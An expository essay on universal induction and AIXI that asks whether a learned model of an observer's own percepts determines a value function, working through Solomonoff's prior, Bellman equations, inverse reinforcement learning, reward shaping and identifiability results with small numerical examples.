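# How a universal model of one's own future observations yields a value function, and how this leads to AIXI

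## Prediction, action and value: the ideas the argument needs

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, later made rigorous. A universal inductor reads a sequence of symbols, keeps every computable hypothesis about its source, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can express, and predicts the next symbol with the weighted mixture. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman, addresses how an agent should choose when it already knows how the world responds to its choices. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) names these two theories as the roots of AIXI, his idealised agent that learns by universal induction and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

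### Programs as hypotheses

Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let it write its output symbol by symbol without ever erasing anything. Then feed it random input, tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a ten-bit program has one chance in 1,024 and an eleven-bit program half that. The universal distribution $M(x)$ is the probability that the output of this machine starts with the string $x$:

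$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, the star stands for any continuation, and the sum is over all programs whose output starts with $x$ and that have no unnecessary bits at the end.

A toy machine with only three working programs shows the arithmetic (a real universal machine has infinitely many). Program 10 prints 01 over and over forever. Program 110 prints a 0 and then only 1s. Program 1110 prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything more. All three outputs begin with 01, so $M(01) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16$.

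The inductor predicts that the bit $b$ will follow the string $x$ with probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. In the toy case, only program 10 continues 01 with a 0, which gives $(1/4)/(7/16) = 4/7$, and only program 110 continues it with a 1, which gives $2/7$. If a 1 then arrives, program 10 is ruled out for good and only program 110 remains. The division is Bayes' rule applied to hypotheses that either fit the data exactly or fail, so the inductor needs no separate learning rule.

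Hypotheses may also be probabilistic, as an equivalent way of writing $M$ shows. In this form, $M$ is a mixture of probability assignments $\nu$, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, instead of a sum over programs that print fixed strings. Here $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of its shortest description. Suppose a fair coin has weight 1/4 and "always 1" has weight 1/8, and three 1s arrive. The coin hypothesis gave that outcome probability 1/8, so its weight falls to 1/32, while "always 1" gave it probability 1 and keeps its weight of 1/8. "Always 1" now has four fifths of the total weight, so the mixture of the two predicts another 1 with probability $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$.

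Going back to the toy machine, the two predictions after 01 add up to 6/7 and not to 1. The missing seventh belongs to program 1110, which fits the data so far and will never print another symbol. For this reason $M$ is only a semimeasure, a probability assignment that may lose some of its total along the way:

$$M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1)$$

In the example this is $7/16 \ge 4/16 + 2/16$. One can rescale the two predictions to sum to 1 (they become 2/3 and 1/3), and Solomonoff described such a normalisation. Another option is to remove the silent programs directly, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that for some universal machines no procedure can approximate the resulting distribution step by step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention an interpretation of the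 missing probability as a chance of death. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, thinks that it is mainly a formal necessity, needed for the class of hypotheses to be large enough to contain its own mixture.

### What convergence guarantees

The case for $M$ as a predictor rests on one inequality. If a hypothesis $\mu$ has weight $w$ in a mixture, the mixture gives every string at least $w$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, because $\mu$ is one of the terms in the sum. Sterkenburg uses this to bound a predictor's total loss, where the loss at each step is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. If $\mu$ has weight 1/8, for example, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of $\mu$ by more than $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, at any point in any infinite sequence.

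Solomonoff's convergence theorem, as stated in Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), bounds the total error of the predictions of $M$. If the data come from a computable distribution $\mu$, the expected squared differences between the predictions of $M$ and those of $\mu$, summed over all time steps, stay below $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 69 plus the constant. Because the infinite sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions of $M$ converge to the true ones with probability 1.

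That theorem allows the source to be random and to change its behaviour over time, but it requires that some program can compute the source's probabilities. Outside that class, $M$ can fail to learn even a simple pattern. In 2009 Hutter listed as an open problem whether $M$ would learn to predict the copied bits in a sequence where each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. By 2015 it was known that on some sequences of this kind, the probability $M$ gives to the copied bit repeatedly falls below 1 by at least a fixed margin, however long the sequence runs. Leike and Hutter use this result in one of their proofs.

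Even inside the class, convergence does not guarantee that every late prediction is good. Hutter points out that $M$ can do badly at time steps whose number has a short description. Roughly, this is because a short program can follow the pattern up to step $2^{1000}$ and break it there, and it keeps a noticeable weight until that step has passed.

The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. Translating programs from one machine to another takes a fixed prefix of, say, 20 bits, which can change a weight by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million. Over a long enough run from a computable source, the prefix stops mattering. For any particular finite string it may still matter, and Sterkenburg notes that the right pair of machines can make the ratio between their two probabilities as large as one likes. He also doubts that the preference for short programs deserves the credit it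 usually gets, because convergence follows from giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight. That seems right for eventual convergence, but the bound above depends on the weights, and under Solomonoff's weights the sources with short descriptions have the small bounds.

Nobody can run this predictor, because $M$ is incomputable. One can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time a program finishes printing $x$, but there is no general way to tell how much remains to be added. Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program can compute $M$. Suppose one could. Then another program could use it to build a sequence that always continues with a bit to which $M$ gives probability at most one half. After $t$ steps, $M$ would give this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the sequence would be computable, so it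 would be one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with some fixed weight $w$, and $M$ could never give it a probability below $w$. If $w = 2^{-20}$, the contradiction appears at step 21. Sterkenburg traces this argument to one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The ratios $M(xb)/M(x)$, which a predictor needs, are harder to approximate than $M$ itself. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but they may overshoot it and fall back on the way.

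So $M$ is an ideal, and results about it are results about an observer with unlimited computing power.

### From watching to acting

Everything so far concerns an observer that only watches. As Hutter writes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." The observer's guesses don't affect the sequence.

Adding decisions need not change this. Taking an umbrella, for example, has no effect on the weather. Suppose carrying it means a loss of 0.2 and getting soaked means a loss of 1. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.3, more than the 0.2 for carrying it, so it is better to take it. Today's choice also has no effect on tomorrow's decision. Hutter calls such cases passive. In them, an agent that minimises its expected loss at each step also minimises it over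 the whole run, and the only difficulty is making the forecast.

By contrast, what a doctor or a chess player sees next depends on what they have just done. The wrong treatment may kill the patient, leaving no chance to try another, and a good chess move may bring an advantage only ten moves later. Hutter calls these cases active and says that their analysis is "immensely more involved". The convergence theorems he could list for acting agents in 2009 were indeed much weaker than those for pure prediction.

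To treat the active case, we split the single stream of symbols into actions and percepts. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and then receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history $h$ is the alternating sequence of all actions and percepts so far. Hutter deliberately includes the reward in the percept, which lets an agent that does not know in advance what will be rewarded learn this in the same way as it learns everything else.

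Two rules together generate the history. The policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and the environment $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Both are needed to determine the probability of a history.

A gardener has a plant with one unripe fruit. Picking it now brings a reward of 0.6 and nothing afterwards. Watering the plant brings no reward at this step, but with probability 0.9 the gardener next sees a ripe fruit, and picking it brings a reward of 1. With probability 0.1 the plant withers and there is never any reward. If the gardener's policy is to water with probability 0.5, the history "water, ripe fruit" has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$.

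### Value

The value function gives the expected total of future reward from a given history, under a given policy and a given environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a version that discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, for each step of delay:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h\right)$$

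The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible futures, given the policy and the environment, and the factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the result between 0 and 1. Hutter's early papers instead add up undiscounted rewards, or losses, to a fixed last step. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and a gardener is looking at a ripe fruit and will certainly pick it, the rewards to come are 1 and then zeros, so the value is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

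The action-value $Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards.

$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a) = \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)\left((1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hae)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$, and $hae$ is the history with the new action and percept appended. Picking the unripe fruit has value $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Watering gives no immediate reward but leads, with probability 0.9, to a history with value 0.5 one step later, so its value is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.225$.

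Averaging the action-values over what the policy does gives back the value of the history, and this relation is the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

For the gardener who waters half the time, this average is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.225 = 0.2625$. The equation is recursive because $Q$ contains the value of the next history, which contains the value of the one after that. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum at every step gives the best achievable value. For the gardener, this value is 0.3, achieved by picking the fruit at once.

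That choice depends on the gardener's impatience. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picking is worth $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ and watering is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, so watering is now better. Only the weight on later rewards differs between the two calculations.

Textbook versions of the Bellman equation usually use states, such as chess positions, to which an agent may return. Here the state is the whole history. Hutter remarks that such a state can occur at most once in an agent's lifetime, so the recursion is less useful in practice than in the textbook case. However, using the whole history removes the need to assume that the world is stationary or that the latest percept contains everything that matters.

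Suppose an observer has a universal model of its own future observations, and its actions help bring those observations about. Does the model already determine a value function? If so, does using the model to choose actions lead to AIXI, or could the observer do without the part that chooses?

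## From a model of one's own observations to a value function

What an observer will see depends partly on what it will do, and what it does depends on what it is after. A model that gets the observations right must therefore take some account of what the observer is after, and this is the basic case for saying that the model already determines a value function. No published text seems to set the argument out whole. Its parts lie in the convergence theory of universal induction, in the theory of universal agents, and in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Put together, they give five premises:

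1. The observer's actions change the probabilities of its percepts.
2. The actions follow a policy, and the policy and the environment are regular enough that some computable distribution describes the percepts they jointly produce.
3. A universal inductor that reads a stream from a computable distribution converges to the true probabilities of that stream.
4. The true probabilities of the percepts depend on the policy.
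5. The policy serves a goal, in that the observer tends to choose the actions that lead to what it values.

If all five hold, then the induced model (the inductor's predictive distribution after learning from the stream) contains information about what the observer values.

The premise about convergence is Solomonoff's theorem. A short calculation shows that, coincidences aside, the percepts depend on the policy because actions make a difference. The premise about goals is the working assumption of inverse reinforcement learning. The inference that combines these premises has no source of its own. The closest published work is probably that of Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents predict their percepts and their own actions as one sequence. But those agents record their actions and receive explicit rewards, so their models never have to infer either from observations alone.

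### Summing out the actions

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a whole history as a product, in which each step contributes the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the percept. An inductor that reads only the percepts has no record of the actions, so it has to allow for every sequence of actions that the observer might have taken. The probability of the percepts is then a sum over all these sequences:

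$$P(e_1 \dots e_n) = \sum_{a_1, \dots, a_n}\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,\nu(e_i \mid h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the history before step $i$. With two possible actions and ten steps the sum has 1,024 terms, and the policy is a factor in every one of them. A correct model of the percepts need not list the policy anywhere, but its probabilities must come out as though it had used the policy to calculate them. (If the inductor recorded the actions too and took them as given, the policy would cancel out of its predictions, and AIXI relies on this.)

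Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use a sum of this kind to infer a goal from a result. A robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been busy for some time, and sees only the state she left it in. For each candidate reward function, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended in this state, and it picks the reward function that makes the state most probable. An unbroken vase in the middle of the room is then evidence that Alice cares about vases, because someone who didn't care would often have broken it by walking straight across the room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a carpet that nobody has walked on. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a robot with no instructions found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred a positive reward for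 apples in baskets, and harvested more.

The smallest case of the sum has one decision that keeps coming back. An observer stands before two doors. The left door shows picture A with probability 0.9 and the right door shows it with probability 0.2; otherwise the picture is B. The inductor reads only the pictures, and after a long run it has learned that A turns up with frequency 0.76. If $p$ is the probability that the observer takes the left door, then

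$$0.76 = 0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)$$

and so $p = 0.56/0.7 = 0.8$. The pictures alone, together with the facts about the doors, give away how the observer chooses.

Getting from choices to values takes a rule that connects them. Shah and colleagues use a logistic choice rule, under which the probability of an action is $\exp(Q(a) - V)$. Here $Q(a)$ is the action-value and $V$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Someone who follows this rule chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value, and almost always takes the better one when the gap is large. When we divide the probability of one action by that of the other, $V$ drops out:

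$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The unit of this difference is the gap that makes the better option about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the worse one. A steadier chooser would show the same odds with a smaller gap in whatever the values measure. If the picture is all that matters about a door, A must be worth $1.39/0.7$, or about 1.98, more than B in the same units, because the left door raises the chance of A by 0.7. The estimate is reasonably stable. After a thousand pictures, the standard error of the frequency is about 0.014, which makes $p$ uncertain by about 0.02 and the value difference by about 0.12.

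The calculation relied on the choice rule and the facts about the doors, neither of which is in the stream of pictures. Without the facts about the doors, a frequency of 0.76 would fit equally well with an observer who always uses one door that shows A 76 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence. They give their robot a full account of how the room works, because without one it is hard to tell whether people produced some feature of the room or it was like that anyway.

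A longer stream can contain more information than the frequency of each picture. Suppose a different observer stays at a door after seeing A and switches after seeing B. In the long run, this observer is at the left door eight ninths of the time and sees A with frequency 0.82. The pictures are no longer independent. The next picture is A with probability 0.88 after an A, but only 0.55 after a B. A model that had learned only the frequency would predict A with probability 0.82 each time. Over time, it would predict less accurately than a model that had learned how the observer reacts to each picture.

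To predict this stream well, a program must in effect keep track of which door the observer is at, even though it never observes the door and may have no variable called "door". Based on the last picture alone, an A raises the probability that the observer was at the left door from 0.89 to 0.97, and a B lowers it to 0.5. The policy then determines where the observer goes next.

### Three meanings of "encodes a value function"

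That the policy leaves its mark on the induced model is a fairly modest claim. The claim that the model encodes a value function is stronger, and it can mean at least three different things:

1. If rewards are among the percepts, the future reward that the model predicts is the value of the policy that the observer will follow.
2. If the actions come from pursuing a goal, a short program for the stream has reason to contain that goal or an equivalent.
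3. One can treat any probability distribution as a preference, by scoring each outcome with the logarithm of its probability.

The last of these is as true of a weather forecast as of a model of an agent, and it doesn't depend on the premises about actions and goals. The other two concern the observer, and they differ in where the value function is supposed to be.

A model is equivalent to a value function if someone can calculate the values from its predictions using a rule from outside the model. It contains a value function if it computes the values as part of making its predictions. For example, anyone with a list of chess results and the rating formula can work out the players' ratings, even though the list contains no ratings. A computer that updates the ratings after each game and uses them to forecast the next one does contain them. Convergence theorems are about predictions, so by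 themselves they can support only equivalence.

### When the rewards are in the stream

Suppose each percept includes a reward, as in Hutter's set-up. A model of the percepts is then also a model of future rewards, and all that remains is to take the discounted average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots) \mid e_1 \dots e_{t-1}\right] = \sum_{a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}} P(a_1 \dots a_{t-1} \mid e_1 \dots e_{t-1})\; V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$$

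The left side depends only on the percept model. The right side is the ordinary value function, averaged over the actions the observer may have taken so far. If the percepts reveal the past actions, for example because the observer can see its own hand on the door handle, only one term of the average remains and the left side equals the value function.

We can check this against the gardener from the previous section, who waters an unripe fruit half the time and picks it half the time, with $\gamma = 0.5$. A model of the gardener's rewards predicts a reward of 0.6 immediately with probability 0.5, a reward of 1 one step later with probability 0.45, and no reward with probability 0.05. The discounted average is $0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.45) = 0.2625$. The Bellman equation gave the same number, but to use it we had to know what watering and picking do.

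Solomonoff's theorem is about predicting the next symbol, but a value depends on the whole future, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a learned model gets the value right. Kim and Lee fill this gap in their proofs with a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If a mixture of probability distributions gives some positive weight to the true one, then with probability 1 its forecasts for all events in the remaining future converge uniformly to the true probabilities. Discounted reward lies between 0 and 1 here, so once all those forecasts are within 0.01 of the truth, the value is too. Discounting also limits how much of the future matters, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 44 steps determine the value to within 0.01.

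In this sense the claim is true almost by definition. It requires very little of the observer and doesn't use the premise about goals. If picture A carries a reward of 1 and someone chooses between the two doors by tossing a fair coin, the model will correctly value this person's future at 0.55, but that value doesn't show what the person wants.

The value is also strictly on-policy. Picking the fruit at once is worth 0.3 to the gardener, but a model that has learned to predict a gardener who waters half the time gives 0.2625. It can't give the value for a gardener with other habits unless someone can separate the policy's contribution from the environment's. Someone also has to specify which part of the percept is the reward, and changing that rule from "the number in the corner of the screen" to something else turns the same model into a different value function. The model combined with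 a reward rule is equivalent to a value function, but nothing so far implies that the program making the predictions contains any values.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent whose model of its observations contains a value function. At each step, the agent calculates, for every past moment in its history, the discounted total of the utility it has received since then. It rounds these totals and adds them to its observations, then looks for the most probable program that explains the extended history. That program has to account for the totals as well as the original observations, so it includes an algorithm for computing them. To act, the agent uses the program to predict the total that would follow each possible next action, and it takes the action with the largest predicted total. The model contains a value function only because the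 designer added these totals to the data it must predict, since ordinary percepts don't include them.

### When the actions serve a goal

Without that help, the reason to expect a goal inside the program is that a goal makes the program shorter. Suppose a building has many doors, the chances of seeing A behind each one change every day, and an observer goes to the door with the best chance every morning. A list of the observer's choices grows every day, whereas the rule "go where A is most likely" takes one line. That rule uses chances the model already has to compute in order to predict the pictures.

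Suppose, for illustration, that the goal and a procedure for pursuing it take 500 bits, and that a table of choices takes one bit per day. The table is shorter until day 500. After 1,000 days, the program with the goal is 500 bits shorter, so Solomonoff's prior gives it $2^{500}$ times the weight. Both programs fit the data perfectly, so their weights differ only because of their lengths.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a measurement. They describe a system both as a device, by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to infer which description fits its behaviour better. A stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep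 the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, plays at a high level even without search. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the goal of winning at go is very easy to state.

They then tested the idea in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter steers a triangle along a path. In the device descriptions, the triangle's moves could depend only on the cell in front of it and its last move. The agent descriptions treated the triangle as having one of the four balloons as its goal and allowed for mistakes. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each kind of description gave to the path, so lower is better.

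| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still scored better because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path with a change of mind counts as an agent's only if the description allows goals to change. With a fixed goal, the agent description's score rises from 30.3 to 92.1, which is worse than the device's.

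The experiment shows that a goal can be the better explanation of ordinary behaviour, but the choice of descriptions favoured this result. The agents had a complete map and were not penalised for planning, while the devices could see only one cell ahead. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict depends on who is explaining the behaviour.

For a universal inductor that choice matters less, because its hypotheses include every program. Orseau and colleagues point out that Solomonoff's prior already contains an "interpreter" for agents, a program of fixed length that takes a goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. The shortest description of an agent as a device is therefore no longer than the description of its goal plus the interpreter. This means that goals don't have to be built into the inductor separately. If the shortest way to account for the stream uses a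 goal, a program that does so is already in the mixture and gains weight as the data come in.

The prior also ignores running time, so it penalizes a program that searches through billions of futures before each prediction only for the few lines that describe the search. Under the speed prior, a variant that penalizes computation, the guarantee is much weaker. The argument from economy is therefore strongest for an ideal inductor and applies less to any learner that has to answer by a deadline. Orseau and colleagues also mention the fully universal version, which puts Solomonoff's weights on the reward functions themselves, and describe it as inverting AIXI.

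If the shortest program for the moves of AlphaGo's network is "search for the move most likely to win", then the model of the network contains a goal and a search, even though the network itself does no searching. The economy argument leads to the most compact account of the observer's behaviour, but the observer may not have anything similar inside.

The goal in the program also need not be one that the observer would acknowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that degenerate accounts are among the simplest ways to split a policy into a planner and a reward. One such account pairs a flat reward with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. This is why the claim includes the words "or an equivalent".

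### Where the premises can fail

#### Actions that make no difference

If taking an umbrella has no effect on the weather, the environment's probabilities are the same for every action and can be factored out of the sum. The remaining factor is the sum of the policy's probabilities over all actions, which is 1. The result therefore doesn't depend on the policy, and an inductor that learns the weather perfectly learns nothing about who carries umbrellas. Likewise, if both doors show A with probability 0.76, every value of $p$ solves the equation. Even when actions do affect the observations, the effect can be too small to use. With doors at 0.77 and 0.75, an error of 0.014 in the frequency becomes an error of about 0.7 in $p$, so a thousand pictures reveal almost nothing about $p$.

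In a richer world, actions affect only some things, and the model learns values only for those. In a room that Shah and colleagues built to show this, a vase stands far from any sensible route Alice could have taken, but directly on the robot's route. Alice would have left the vase whole whether or not she cared about it, so the robot infers a weight of almost zero for broken vases and walks through the vase. When the robot knows where Alice started, summing over her possible pasts doesn't help, because none of the likely ones involves the vase.

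#### Policies too complex to learn

Convergence requires a computable source. If the policy and the environment are both computable, the sum over actions is too, because each step has only finitely many actions. An observer that takes the left door with probability 0.8 therefore meets this requirement, as does one that learns and changes its habits by a computable rule.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that, by default, AIXI is not even limit computable, so no program can produce guesses about its actions that are guaranteed to eventually settle on the right ones. One reason is that it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, even though AIXI may take either one if they do. The problem remains undecidable even if we accept a policy within some fixed margin of the best.

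A related limit is that Solomonoff induction can't predict itself, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. To work out the next bit under every hypothesis without getting stuck on programs that loop forever, the inductor needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a program will ever stop. But a halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use the oracle. The inductor uses it, so the inductor is not one of its own hypotheses.

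This is a problem for the argument, because an observer that picks its actions by consulting its own universal model has a policy at least as hard to compute as the model, and its percepts may well come from a source that the model does not include. The theorem requires the class of hypotheses to contain the true distribution, a condition Kim and Lee call a grain of truth. Here, the true distribution depends on the predictor built from that same class. If the condition fails, the theorem guarantees nothing, though the predictions might still be good. The condition holds for any observer that a computer could simulate, but the ideal observer with which the question began needs an extra construction, such as a reflective oracle, to satisfy it.

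#### Prediction without a goal

A lookup table that lists the observer's response to every history predicts exactly as well as a program with a goal, until the table runs out of entries. The 500-bit example is one case of a general point made in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*: a table grows with the number of entries, however cleverly they are encoded, and beyond some size a program that computes the function is shorter. Tables therefore lose their weight when the stream is long and varied.

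A policy that performs well across many environments may not need a goal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks whether such a policy must have the structure of an agent, and treats both answers as possible. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* gives a partial result for policies that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. It proves that automata which meet certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature. This rules out some arbitrary designs, but it is far from showing that these automata must have goals.

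A short reflex is a more serious rival to a goal than a table is. In the grid world, "When there is a wall in front, turn right" beat every available goal by a wide margin. The thermostat is a harder case because the reflex and the goal give the same predictions as long as the heater works, so no temperature reading can shift their relative weights. If the program with the reflex is three bits shorter than the one with the goal, it keeps eight times the weight during that time. We could tell the two apart only if the heater broke and the system tried something else to warm the room.

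## How much of the value function the model determines

Suppose the inductor has learned a perfect model of the observer's stream. If the stream includes rewards, the model already gives the value of the policy that the observer follows. The problem is harder when rewards never appear in the stream, because they must then be inferred from the observer's behavior.

The two-door calculation went from a frequency of 0.76 for picture A to a value difference of ln 4, on the belief that the doors show A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 instead. Then

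$$0.76 = 0.8\,p + 0.4\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 0.9$ and a value difference of $\ln 9$, about 2.20. Since the left door now raises the chance of A by only 0.4, picture A must be worth about 5.5 more than B, where the earlier answer was 1.98. The pictures are the same in both cases. The stream does exclude some beliefs about the doors (0.7 and 0.5 can't produce 0.76, however the observer chooses), but any pair with one door above 0.76 and the other below it will fit.

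The choice rule matters just as much. With the original doors and $p = 0.8$, the logistic rule gave a difference of ln 4. An observer who takes the better door 60 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin would also choose the left door 80 per cent of the time if it were the better one. Under that rule, $p$ shows that the left door is better, but not by how much. If the observer follows the logistic rule with its sign reversed, so that it favours the door it values less, the right door is better by ln 4.

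### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even someone who knows the environment and the choice rule can't recover a unique reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition from the Bellman equation. If rewards depend only on the current state, the immediate reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. The policy's action must then lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, trivially passes this test for every policy, because all states then have the same value.

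Excluding constant rewards still leaves a large family. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the new state and subtracts that of the old one:

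$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the agent gains an extra reward on arriving in each state and loses the same amount, after discounting, on leaving it. The extra rewards therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. A bonus of 0.1 for entering a room, with no penalty for leaving it, can change the best action, because an agent could walk in and out forever to collect it. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, that is sure to preserve the best action without further assumptions about the environment.

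Shaping changes the value function more than it changes the policy. The new value of a state is $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. If we choose $\Phi = V$, the new value function is zero everywhere.

For the patient gardener with $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving out the scaling factor $1-\gamma$, a ripe fruit is worth 1 and an unripe one that the gardener waters is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. After shaping with these values, the gardener gets 0.09 when the fruit ripens, $-0.81$ when the plant withers, $-0.21$ for picking the fruit early, and 0 for picking it ripe. Watering now has an expected total of $0.9 \times 0.09 - 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0$, which beats $-0.21$ by the same margin as before. This gardener acts exactly as the original one does, even though it gets no reward for picking ripe fruit. So behaviour can determine at most how much better one action is than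 another in the same situation, not how good the situation is.

The model determines even that only if the observer sometimes picks the worse action. If a gardener always waters, picking early must be worth less than 0.81, but it could be worth 0.6, 0 or $-1000$. If the gardener follows the logistic rule and waters 55 per cent of the time, the gap between the two values must be about 0.2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves general versions of both statements. Knowing an optimal policy doesn't rule out any change of reward that keeps the same actions optimal. If the observer chooses by the logistic rule and we know how steady its choices are, we can rule out every change except shaping and one other, called S'-redistribution.

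S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, suppose we add 1 to the gardener's reward when the watered fruit ripens and subtract 9 when the plant withers. These outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the changes cancel on average, and no behaviour in this garden could reveal them.

In a drier garden, the redistribution changes what the gardener does. If watered plants wither with probability 0.2, watering is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so the original gardener still waters. The redistributed reward adds $0.8 - 9 \times 0.2 = -1$, which lowers the value of watering to $-0.28$, so a gardener with that reward picks early. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution can give an action any expected reward. A perfect model of behaviour in one environment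 may therefore provide no reliable information about which actions are best under the same values in a slightly different one. They point out that the result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, they can't be redistributed in this way.

A stream also contains less information than a policy. An optimal agent never visits some places it could have visited, and the stream barely constrains the rewards there. They only have to be such that going there isn't attractive. Skalse and colleagues stress that behaviour from several environments can narrow the ambiguity, and that much of it is harmless to someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The ambiguity still matters to a reader who wants to know what the observer values.

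### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

All these results take the choice rule as given. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They define a planner as whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it may be rational, biased or perverse. They assume complete knowledge of a person's policy $\pi$ and of the environment. The remaining task is to find the right pair of planner $p$ and reward $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

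Every reward function has a planner that turns it into $\pi$, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce $\pi$. Suppose an observer goes each morning to the door with the best chance of showing A. It may like A and plan well. It may dislike A and have a planner that always selects the action its reward function ranks lowest. Or it may have no preferences about pictures and have a planner that picks that door whatever the reward. All three explanations give the same action after every possible history, including histories that never occur, so no experiment on behaviour could distinguish them. Moving the observer to new environments, which helps with the ambiguities above, therefore need not help here.

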